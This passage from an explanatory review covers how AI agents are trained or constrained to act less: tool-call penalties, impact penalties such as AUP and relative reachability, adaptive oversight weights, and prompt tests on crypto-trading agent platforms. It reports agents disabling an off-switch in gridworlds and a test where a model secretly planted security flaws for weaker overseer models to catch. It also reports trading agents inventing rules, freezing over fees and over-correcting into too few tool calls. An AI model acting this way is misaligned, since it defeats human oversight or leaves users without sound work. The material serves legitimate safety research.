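### Adding cases where waiting is right

A penalty for tool calls can't teach an agent restraint if every attempt in a group makes a call. *Learning When Not to Act* therefore switches off the tools in at least two of the 16 attempts at each question. If those attempts succeed, that is direct evidence that the call was unnecessary, and if they fail while the others succeed, that is evidence that it was needed.

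Developers can also write examples of restraint. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office and trained small models on examples of efficient, careful work. An agent had to ask before deleting an event or sending an email, and avoid looking up information it already had. The examples raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in training, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. The model also wrote about a third as much text as before.

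They then paired correct actions with mistakes made at the same point in a task. A program identified wasteful calls by replaying the task without each one and checking whether the final state was the same. Training the model to avoid the mistakes gave no improvement over further training on correct examples alone. This may be because the model had already learned most of what the pairs could teach, so pairs could still help as a first step. The result does suggest that developers should write good examples of waiting before collecting examples of needless action.

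The habit of asking first carried over only partly to the online shop. The training data didn't indicate which tools had irreversible effects, and the model had linked the habit to particular tool names.

Training on examples of refusal can make an agent much worse at calling tools. Many public training sets contain standard replies in which the assistant declines to use a tool. Training on these replies cut the model's accuracy on one part of an independent tool-calling test from 88.0% to 31.4%, although its results on the office tasks looked perfect. Filtering them out brought accuracy back up to 84.8%.

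### Training models to leave their answer alone

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies a game in which leaving an answer unchanged is often the best move. In Group Binary Search, each of 2 to 17 players picks a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns how far the total was from the target or, in half of the games, only whether it was too high or too low. Players can't communicate, and the game ends after 15 rounds if they haven't found the target.

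The feedback is exact, but it reflects everyone's choices. Suppose the total for three players is 30 below the target. If each adds 30, the total rises by 90 and is now 60 too high. If each then subtracts 60, it ends up 120 too low. The group would have reached the target if each player had added 10, or if one had added 30 while the others made no change.

The researchers ran games with four models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and compared them with human groups from a 2011 study. They measured the slope of the change in each group's total against its last error, where −1 would be an exact correction. The human average was −0.767, so a group that was 10 too high lowered its total by about 7.7 on average. The models averaged −1.386, which would lower the total by about 13.9. Of the 21 slopes for individual models and conditions, 19 were steeper than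 the human slope in the same condition.

The models also changed their guesses much more often than people did. With many models, almost every player changed its guess each round at first, and the players changed only slightly less often as the group approached the target. Human players changed less as they got closer, especially in larger groups. In games with exact feedback, no model ever kept one number for the whole game, but 4% of people in small groups and 19% in the largest groups did, which left fewer changing guesses for the others to respond to.

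This overreaction didn't always lead to worse results. In groups of two or three with exact feedback, people needed 4.3 rounds on average and the models needed between 5.0 and 11.3. But when players learned only the direction of the error, people needed 9.3 rounds and every model was faster. Knowing the size of the error helped people, but most models gained little from it or did worse with it.

Telling the models to be restrained didn't help. One prompt included the group's total and a suggestion that a player react less if the group kept overshooting. In five of six comparisons, models given this prompt took longer to find the target.

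The researchers then used GRPO to train a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to keep its previous guess. They showed it histories of simulated games and sampled 32 replies to each. A reply earned 1 point if it kept the guess and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the reasoning sound. A reply that changed the guess earned nothing, and one that kept it with incoherent reasoning lost a quarter of a point. Training ran for two stages of 100 steps, starting with histories in which the player had never changed its guess.

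The model almost never kept its guess before training, but did so nearly 100% of the time by the end. Versions from the middle of the second stage often solved more games, in fewer rounds, than versions at either extreme. The researchers tested each version on a small number of games, so the exact best point is uncertain.

A simple calculation suggests why moderate restraint works best. Suppose each of n players changes their number with probability q and, when they do, corrects the whole error. The group reaches the target immediately if exactly one player moves, which is most likely when q = 1/n. Players should therefore stay put half the time in a group of two, 67% in a group of three and 94% in a group of 17. With three players, exactly one then moves in about 44% of rounds, whereas this never happens if they all always move or all always stay put.

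The experiment rewarded players for staying put rather than for reaching the target, so a player who never moved got the highest possible score. GRPO can clearly change how often a model acts, but the model couldn't learn when to act from this reward. The researchers could find the useful versions of the model only by playing the game with each one. A reward for finding the target in fewer rounds would have measured the right thing, although each player's score would then have depended on everyone else's moves.

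### Reducing the noise

The most direct way to reduce noise is to average more results, but halving the noise takes four times as many attempts. Comparing both options on the same tasks can take far fewer. In the earlier example, suppose the tool call turns failure into success on 3% of tasks and success into failure on 1%, with no change on the rest. A developer who runs every task both ways then needs about 780 pairs instead of 6,000 attempts per option. This works only if the result on each task is otherwise repeatable.

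An agent that learns from its own record can average out noise in its feedback by revising its strategy less often. In *EvolveTrade*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a trading agent that divided its money each day between cash and shares in 15 large US companies. A second call to the agent's underlying model reviewed its recent decisions and returns, then rewrote its instructions. Over three separate months of 2025, the agent earned an average of 0.2% a month when its instructions changed every day, 1.8% when they changed every five days and 1.5% when they changed every seven.

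The researchers suggest that daily revisions were responses to noise. But waiting means the agent keeps following a bad instruction until the next review. The results for five and seven days are too close to show which interval is best.

The agent also had lower turnover than a version with the same tools and fixed instructions in each of six test months, and it earned more after costs in four of them. But the lower turnover explains little of the difference in returns. In January 2025, the agent returned 5.0% after costs, compared with 3.1% for the fixed version. Lower trading costs account for only about 0.1 percentage points of that gap, and the rest came from holding different shares.

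Other methods reduce the bias that comes from choosing the highest noisy estimate. Van Hasselt's two sets of estimates, described earlier, are each trained on about half the data, so each is about 41% noisier than a single set would be. They can also undervalue good opportunities. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and the better action has the higher estimate in the first set only 70% of the time. The second set's estimate for the chosen action will then average 0.7, though an agent that knew the better action would get 1. Undervaluing opportunities in this way can make an agent too reluctant to seek situations where it has something useful to do.

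Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2016), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, replace the highest estimate with a softer average. With a default policy that gives every option equal weight, its form is

value = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × estimate))

The formula gives nearly the plain average of the estimates when β is close to zero, and approaches the highest estimate as β grows. In the earlier example of ten worthless options, it gives about 0.2 on average when β is 0.5, while the highest estimate averages about 1.5.

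The same softness also understates real differences. If one of the ten options is truly worth 1 and the estimates are exact, the formula still gives only 0.13. Fox and colleagues therefore start with soft updates and sharpen them as evidence accumulates. In their simulated problems, the method learned faster and lost less while learning.

A designer could give waiting most of the weight in the default policy, so that the agent would act only as evidence for acting built up. Language-model training often includes a similar penalty for moving away from the original model. If that model already calls tools too readily, the penalty also makes that habit harder to train away.

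### Checking for over-correction

Training can almost eliminate tool calls. When Ye and colleagues applied Wang, Qian and colleagues' method to a model with 27 billion parameters, calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after 300 steps. Once every attempt in a group avoids tools, GRPO can't compare them with an attempt that used one, so the model can't learn that a call would have helped. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues added a stored successful attempt that used tools to every group. They also penalized attempts for evidence they failed to collect. With these changes, call counts stayed well above zero at all three model sizes.

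But an average well above zero can still be too low. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that typically require two facts, Ye and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model got 75.8% right before training. After training, the economical version got 63.2% and the more thorough version got 70.4%. These questions involved less waste than GAIA, so the same restraint cut useful searches. A developer should therefore test the agent on tasks with few unnecessary steps, as well as on those where it used to waste the most.

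Some measures can hide the accuracy an agent loses by making too few tool calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues report *tool productivity*, the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored about 0.43 on factual questions after PPO training. At that point, an extra call for each question would improve the score only if it raised accuracy by more than 43 percentage points, so a 40-point gain would lower the score. It is safer to report accuracy and calls separately, or to subtract the real cost of the calls from the value of the right answers.

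Turnover can mislead in the same way. In April 2026, when the market rose, Kim and colleagues' self-revising agent kept 40% of its money in cash and earned 3.5% after trading costs. A simpler agent without tools kept 4% in cash and earned 11.4% after costs, despite higher turnover and higher trading costs. The self-revising agent also held more cash and earned less than its fixed counterpart in April 2025, when the market fell sharply and then recovered. A developer could check whether the self-revising agent had become too cautious by replaying many separate months and comparing its cash holdings with the returns that followed.

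## Penalising an agent's side effects

A fixed penalty per call is the same for reading a file as for deleting it. An *impact penalty* takes away more reward for actions that change the world more. Researchers designed such penalties for agents whose reward leaves out something important, such as a cleaning robot that earns points for a clean floor but loses none for breaking a vase. An agent that overtrades has a different fault, so an impact penalty may not help it.

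Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an early version. They were concerned with very powerful AI, which might filter spam by shutting down the internet. Since no designer could list every such act in advance, they proposed penalising large changes of any kind:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much the world differs from one where nobody had switched the AI on, and μ sets how much that difference matters. To measure R, they suggest comparing the likely values, in the two worlds, of millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of these, while one that filtered spam would disturb hardly any.

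Later versions have the same form:

reward − λ × distance between what happens and a baseline

The penalty is weighted by λ, so a large benefit can outweigh it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase to take a short cut with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the penalty for breaking anything is 10 points, the short cut earns 1 point and the omelette earns 50. The agent will walk around the vase but break the eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the omelette.

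### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the world as it was when the agent started. But the world also changes for other reasons, and the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a *gridworld*, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone. With two of the three penalties they tested using this baseline, it took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

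A second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the customer, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. In both gridworlds, a penalty meant to limit side effects led to an excess action that the agent mostly avoided without the penalty.

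The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Doing nothing then incurs no penalty, and the agent is penalised only once for each effect, so it gains nothing by undoing its work. This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The designer therefore has to simulate what would follow both from the action and from doing nothing.

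| Baseline | Mistake it invites | How a coding agent could make it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Preventing changes made by others | Reverting a colleague's edits |
| Never having acted | Undoing its own success | Restoring a bug after earning the reward for fixing it |
| Doing nothing at this step | Ignoring harm that inaction would also cause | Leaving a faulty job running |

### Measuring how much has changed

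A simple measure of change is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. Any irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* avoids this by counting how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = (1/N) × sum over all states of max(R_baseline − R_now, 0)

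N is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it can't. Suppose a folder holds three files with no backup, and the agent can only delete files. Each file is either present or gone, so there are eight possible states. Deleting one file makes four of them unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Deleting all three makes seven unreachable, so the penalty is 7/8. If the agent could restore the files from a recycle bin, the penalty would be zero.

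The measure gives 0.5 both to deleting a rubbish file and to deleting the only copy of a password list. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, measures what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent several extra goals besides its task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could still collect after action a if it then pursued only that goal. The agent's new reward is

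task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

Suppose there are two extra goals, and after doing nothing the agent could still earn 10 on the first and 5 on the second. Deleting a file would reduce the 10 to 4 and leave the 5 unchanged. The relative change is 6/15 = 0.4, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is about 0.27, and the agent should delete the file only if doing so is worth more than that.

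The extra goals don't have to include what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, reasoning that an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many others. In one gridworld, five random goals were enough.

AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. If it penalised only losses, an agent could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on lets it achieve more. But penalising gains also discourages useful improvements, such as making a backup.

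### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent could finish its task with or without causing a particular side effect. In the fifth, it could reach its goal only by disabling an off-switch, so the best outcome was for it to leave the switch alone and not finish the task.

| Method | Leaves crate movable | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet pass |
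|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The penalised agents in the table had a perfect model of their world. A version of AUP that learned without such a model interfered with the off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and missed the delayed effect. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised gains.

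Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures worked well with the stepwise baseline in their own gridworlds. But for each penalty they chose the weight that did best on a safe-performance score hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score for a real task could put it in the reward and would hardly need an impact penalty.

SafeLife, a harder test, is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent can destroy fragile green patterns while it builds or removes others. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) based its penalty on a single extra goal, derived from a network trained to compress images of the game. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

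| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task and usually didn't reduce the reward. However, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels the agents had trained on. An agent can also still do damage while it is learning.

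Another agent was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state, a simpler penalty than AUP's. It caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent in two of the three tasks without random changes, but earned less reward in all three. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned no reward.

Both studies found that too large a penalty weight λ stops an agent from doing its task. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the extra goals. This made the relative change 1 and the reward for finishing 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

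### A hundred trades and one deletion

An impact penalty suits actions that take away an agent's future choices, which most small trades don't do. Suppose an agent manages a $10,000 account and makes a hundred trades of $1,000 each. Each trade earns 50 cents before a $1 fee, so it loses money and is excessive, but the agent's reward leaves out the fee. Each trade also reduces what the agent can still do with the account by about 0.01%. If the designer sets the weight so that losing the whole account carries a $100 penalty, the penalty per trade is only 1 cent, much less than the 50 cents the agent is rewarded for.

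Now suppose another agent can save $5 in storage costs by deleting a file that half of its possible future work depends on. With the same weight, the penalty for the deletion is $50. The table compares this penalty with a charge of $1 for each action.

| | A hundred trades | One deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before any deduction | $50 | $5 |
| Impact penalty | $1 | $50 |
| Charge of $1 per action | $100 | $1 |
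| Stopped by the impact penalty? | No | Yes |
| Stopped by the charge? | Yes | No |

The designer could stop the trades by making the impact penalty more than 50 times as large, but any action that changed the agent's options by 1% would then cost more than $50, which would block a lot of ordinary work. It makes more sense to use both deductions and set the charge at the action's real cost, as in training.

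Neither deduction corrects an agent that mistakes noise for information. If the agent wrongly expects to earn $3 per trade, it will keep trading despite the $1 charge. It needs better estimates of its gains, for example through shrinkage.

Turner and colleagues proved a limit that helps explain why trades cost so little in the SafeLife version of AUP. If an agent can move between two situations in k steps in either direction, then for any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, their values differ by at most

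(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

where γ sets how much the agent values later rewards. With the study's γ of 0.97, the limit is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step, compared with about 33 for an irreversible one. A trade isn't perfectly reversible, because the fee is gone, but a small fee leaves it close.

Relative reachability is less predictable here because its penalty depends on how account balances are rounded as well as on the trade. Each fee can put some balances out of reach if the description of the world records every cent, but most fees make no difference if it rounds balances to the nearest $100.

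An impact penalty could discourage the large, risky positions that led to liquidations on DXAP, because a position bought mostly with borrowed money can wipe out an account and, with it, everything the agent could have done with the money. The penalty would still ignore most of the needless small trades.

#### Reversibility scores for language-model agents

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical for an agent with access to email, files and a web browser. Some recent methods instead score how easily each action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those that are permanent. It points out that designers can lower the cost of changing plans by adding ways to undo actions or leaving irreversible steps until last.

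*POLAR* (2026) turns similar categories into a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse can score 1, and a permanent one scores 0. Any loss from undoing an action lowers its score, so a booking that the agent can cancel for an 80% refund might score 0.8. *Learning to Undo* (2025) deducts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward for each action, where Φ is the action's estimated reversibility. The deduction for a trade with a Φ of 0.999 would be a thousandth of the deduction for a permanent deletion, so this method would also let most small trades through.

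Kovalenko and Redchych label irreversible actions and wasteful repetition separately, which lets designers write a separate rule for each. They class a tool as destructive if its consequences are permanent. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it. A second label records whether repeating a call has any further effect. Moving a meeting to 3 p.m. twice has the same result as moving it once, but creating the meeting twice leaves a duplicate.

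### How noise makes actions look harmful

An agent has to estimate the values in the AUP formula, and its errors don't cancel out. Suppose an action changes nothing that matters, so Q(a) and Q(nothing) are truly equal, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of s. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The penalty uses its absolute value, which for a bell curve averages √(2/π) times the standard deviation:

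average false change = √(2/π) × √2 × s = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

The null action has no such error, because the formula compares its estimate with itself. Noise therefore adds a false penalty to harmless actions but never to doing nothing. Increasing the number of extra goals makes this error steadier but doesn't reduce it, because the formula takes absolute values before summing across goals.

The effect is smaller for actions that really do change something.

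| True change | Average measured change | Added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13s | 1.13s |
| s | 1.40s | 0.40s |
| 2s | 2.10s | 0.10s |
| 5s | 5.00s | almost 0 |

Noise thus adds most to the penalty for harmless actions and hardly changes the penalty for seriously harmful ones. Over many actions, the added penalty can be large. Suppose the errors are 5% of the average value of the extra goals and λ is 0.67. Each harmless action then receives a false penalty of about 0.038. For a task that takes 20 such actions, the total would be about 0.76, most of a reward of 1 for finishing it. With errors of 7%, the total would exceed the reward, and the agent would do better not to start.

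This bias works in the opposite direction to maximisation bias, which makes an agent act too readily. A system can have both, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

The false penalty is smaller if the two estimates share most of their error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 1.13s to 0.36s. Penalising only losses would halve it, but would also remove the penalty for disabling an off-switch. A designer could also ignore changes too small to distinguish from noise, at the risk of missing small harms that add up.

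No published experiment seems to have measured this effect directly. In SafeLife, agents earned less reward as the number of training levels increased. Turner and colleagues suggest that the extra goal became noisier and harder to learn, which fits the calculation. But side effects also tended to rise, so extra caution can't be the whole explanation.

### Objections to impact penalties

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, noting that the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car if inaction would have caused a crash anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a designer has to work out such a policy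 for each task. The problem also affects trading agents with open positions, because the stepwise baseline does not penalise holding a dangerous position but may penalise closing it.

The stepwise baseline also removes useful reasons to clean up. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the open door would let the wind knock over a vase, the agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing it does not reduce the penalty. One proposal is to return to the never-acted baseline and keep rewarding the agent while its task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that this could give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that many tasks have no clear end. They suggest modelling cause and effect, so that the agent can undo intermediate steps, such as opening the door, but not the task's intended results.

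AUP can also misjudge plans with several steps, because it estimates delayed effects by assuming that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. An agent that cancels a flight to book a better one would be penalised as if it never made the second booking. This would discourage sensible cancellations as well as careless ones. Simulating the agent's actual plan would be fairer, but a bad plan could then hide the harm.

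Lindner and colleagues also warn that an agent may stop acting in a world where small changes have large effects, because the better it predicts those effects, the more change it expects from every action. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that changes the result of a close election by serving an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because the AI couldn't have predicted it. Lindner and colleagues therefore favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than comparing two exact futures. This would suit markets, where even a small order can change the sequence of later trades without making any particular price more likely.

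A side-effect penalty can also fail to distinguish harmful changes from harmless or beneficial ones. An agent running a chemical plant and penalised for each kilogram of waste might choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. It would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so took no effort. AUP can give more weight to goals that people care about, but the designer then has to specify human values, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

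Even if each agent has little impact, many agents together may have a lot. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each agent indifferent to whether the others exist, but describe this as a patch for one known problem, not a general solution.

Choosing the penalty's weight may be the hardest practical problem. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that the safe range might be so narrow that a designer could miss it and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning and also suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask a person.

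### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change in response to the agent's mistakes. A main model proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score, U. Other models, called *overseers*, also score each action. The penalty, Δ, adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, observes the harm ℓ on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

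next λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful action, so λ stays steady on average only if one action in 20 does harm.

Overman and Bayati prove that harm can't stay above the target in the long run. Above some weight L, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the system always chooses the default, which they assume is harmless. The weight can therefore never rise more than one step above L. Since each harmful action pushes the weight up, this limits how many there can be:

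average harm over n actions ≤ α + [(L − starting λ)/η + 1]/n

If L is 3, the starting weight is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The limit holds even if an opponent chooses the situations.

#### What the tests found

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of work. In about half the cases, they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed each patch without seeing the whole program. The default was the patch with the least work, which never contained a planted flaw.

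The last column of the table is a benchmark calculated from the study's results. It shows what a system would achieve at the same rate of flawed patches if it chose at random between always taking the default and never applying a penalty.

| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
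| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but that doesn't show that the overseers recognised flawed patches. Even overseers that scored at random could meet the target, because the rising weight would push the system back to the default. The overseers' value is in how many more issues the system solves than the random choice does. In the table, this difference is 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, or one to four issues. At the 5% target, the system solved seven more issues than the default alone and accepted 15 flawed patches.

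Adapting the weight helped more clearly when conditions changed. In another test, the share of issues with a planted flaw rose abruptly from 20% to 80%. With a target of 5%, the system accepted flawed patches on 6.1% of issues while that share was high. A majority vote of the overseers, with a threshold refitted to all past results, accepted them on 18.2%.

The method also reduced unethical choices in two text adventure games. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 30.0% to 8.2% while the agent kept 76% of its reward. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the game and judged the violations, in separate calls.

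Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a gridworld where harm is more likely in summer than in winter. At almost the same rate of harmful steps, the adaptive method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed weight. In a 70-step example from winter, the fixed-weight agent once waited 33 steps in a row, while the adaptive agent never waited more than 12. But across that example and a matching one from summer, the adaptive agent did slightly more total harm, 116 units against 107. Its controller counted how often the agent did harm, not how much, so a step that broke one vase could count the same as a step that broke a hundred.

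#### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee requires the default to be harmless and every other action to have a penalty above zero. If the overseers can't tell a harmful action from the default, the system will keep choosing the harmful action. Errors in the overseers' scores can shift the penalty by up to twice the sum of their largest possible errors. If errors shrink the penalty for harmful actions, the penalty needs a higher weight to prevent those actions, which also makes the system more cautious about harmless ones.

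The system must also find out whether each action did harm. Delayed reports only slow the correction, and random errors that average out to zero matter less over time, but a consistent error can permanently raise the rate of harm above the target. Overman and Bayati also note that the method controls a long-run rate of harm and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

The weight also falls after every harmless action, so a long safe period makes the system increasingly likely to depart from the default until something goes wrong. If the weight fell below zero, the formula would reward the system for these departures. In the coding test, the researchers kept the weight from falling below zero.

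Applying the method to overtrading would require a suitable definition of harm. Counting every losing trade as harmful would be a mistake, because good trades often lose money. Suppose an agent makes only worthwhile trades, 40% of which lose money, and the target is 10%. The controller would let it trade at only about a quarter of its decisions, however good the other opportunities were. A better definition would count a trade as harmful if its expected gain didn't cover its cost, but that requires the estimate the agent got wrong. If the default is to hold, the method also can't count a missed opportunity as harm, because it assumes the default is harmless.

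## Limiting activity through prompts, software and approval

Most people who use an AI agent can't retrain its model, but they can often change its harness, the machinery around the model. Barton and colleagues, who ran two trading platforms for AI agents, argue that the harness determines an agent's behaviour more than anything the model decides in text. Testing this requires varying the harness and the model separately, but almost all of their evidence on activity comes from changing the harness while keeping the same model.

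### Prompt tests at DX Terminal Pro

DX Terminal Pro, the first platform, ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. Its 3,505 agents traded their users' money in 12 newly launched joke cryptocurrencies, and each swap carried a 2.3% fee. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the same prompt template. Users couldn't choose individual trades, but they could adjust five settings on a scale of 1 to 5, including trading activity and trade size, and add a written strategy. The software called each agent about every five minutes, making 7.5 million calls across all agents. The agents took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, so they changed nothing on about 96% of calls.

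Before the launch, Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times in three weeks. Nof1 had changed several parts of its prompt at once, but Barton and colleagues usually made one small change and repeated their measurements on the same situations. In one version, the eighth paragraph stated that every trade cost 2.3% in fees, and the model mentioned this in 3% of its recorded reasoning. When they moved the sentence to the first paragraph, the model mentioned the fees in 74% of its recorded reasoning, although the wording, the model and the market were unchanged.

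This caused fee paralysis, and fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions to observe. The researchers cut that share to below 10% by no longer putting the fee first and by mentioning it alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10 to 50%.

This doesn't show that the extra trades were worth making. If a token is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, buying it has no expected gain, and the agent still pays the fee. Comparing the fee with the size of daily price moves makes the fee look small, but it doesn't help the agent predict which way the price will move. The researchers tracked how often agents traded and how much of their money they invested, but not whether the added trades covered their costs, so some of the earlier refusals may have been correct.

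They also tried setting a minimum share of calls on which agents should observe, which varied by activity setting. The model treated these minimums as targets. Agents on the highest activity setting traded on 8.3% of calls, less often than those on level 3 (10.7%) or level 4 (12.9%). After comparative wording replaced the percentages, agents on higher settings again traded more often. Similarly, some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly a third of their money in each token, and rebalanced towards it on every call. A no-trade band would have prevented most of those corrections.

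Some agents treated the passing of time as a reason to trade, noting for example that their last trade was six calls ago. The researchers made this less common by using the prompt to ban trading on a fixed rhythm and by removing repeated observations from the agents' memory.

In other cases the agents lacked information. The organisers periodically removed the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders with another token. When one such token's price crashed before its removal, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid more. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation before describing the crash, the share of money that agents kept invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. A trading limit could have blocked some of the sales, but the agents would still have misunderstood what their tokens were worth.

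Agents also made up rules to justify their decisions. Before the launch, prompt changes cut the share of sales based on invented rules from 57% to 3%. During the live event, Barton and colleagues found that the share of trades with fabricated reasons fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks, but the share for decisions to observe stayed between 41 and 54%. An agent that often chooses to observe may therefore be doing so for bad reasons.

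The researchers did not change the final prompt during the event. Agents using the same model traded on 2.8% of calls at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. Users chose their own settings, so other differences between users may explain part of this gap, but the prompt tests before the launch are evidence that the setting itself had an effect.

The top setting may not be sensible even if the settings are in the right order. At 12 calls an hour, trading on 16.8% of calls means about 48 trades a day. If each trade moved only 2% of the agent's money, fees would take about 2.2% of it a day, or 37% over the 21 days. Only 16.2% of agents made a profit, and the median agent lost about half of its money. But users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so most of the typical user's loss probably went to other users rather than to fees.

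### Changes tested on DXAP

On DXAP, the successor platform, the best-supported improvement was a pair of automatic exit orders, set when a position opened, that closed it after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. In a paired comparison on recorded positions, Barton and colleagues found that these orders improved the result by 39 basis points, or 0.39%, per position (interval 21 to 57). About 23 of the 39 points came from the 205 positions that the exchange had liquidated. None of the 16 exit rules they tested made the agents profitable.

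This is good evidence for automatic exits but not for trading less, because the agents opened the same positions either way. In live trading, an agent whose position closed early might also open another, which would add fees that the comparison left out. Automatic exits can also fail. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. The researchers recommend opening a position and setting its exits in a single step.

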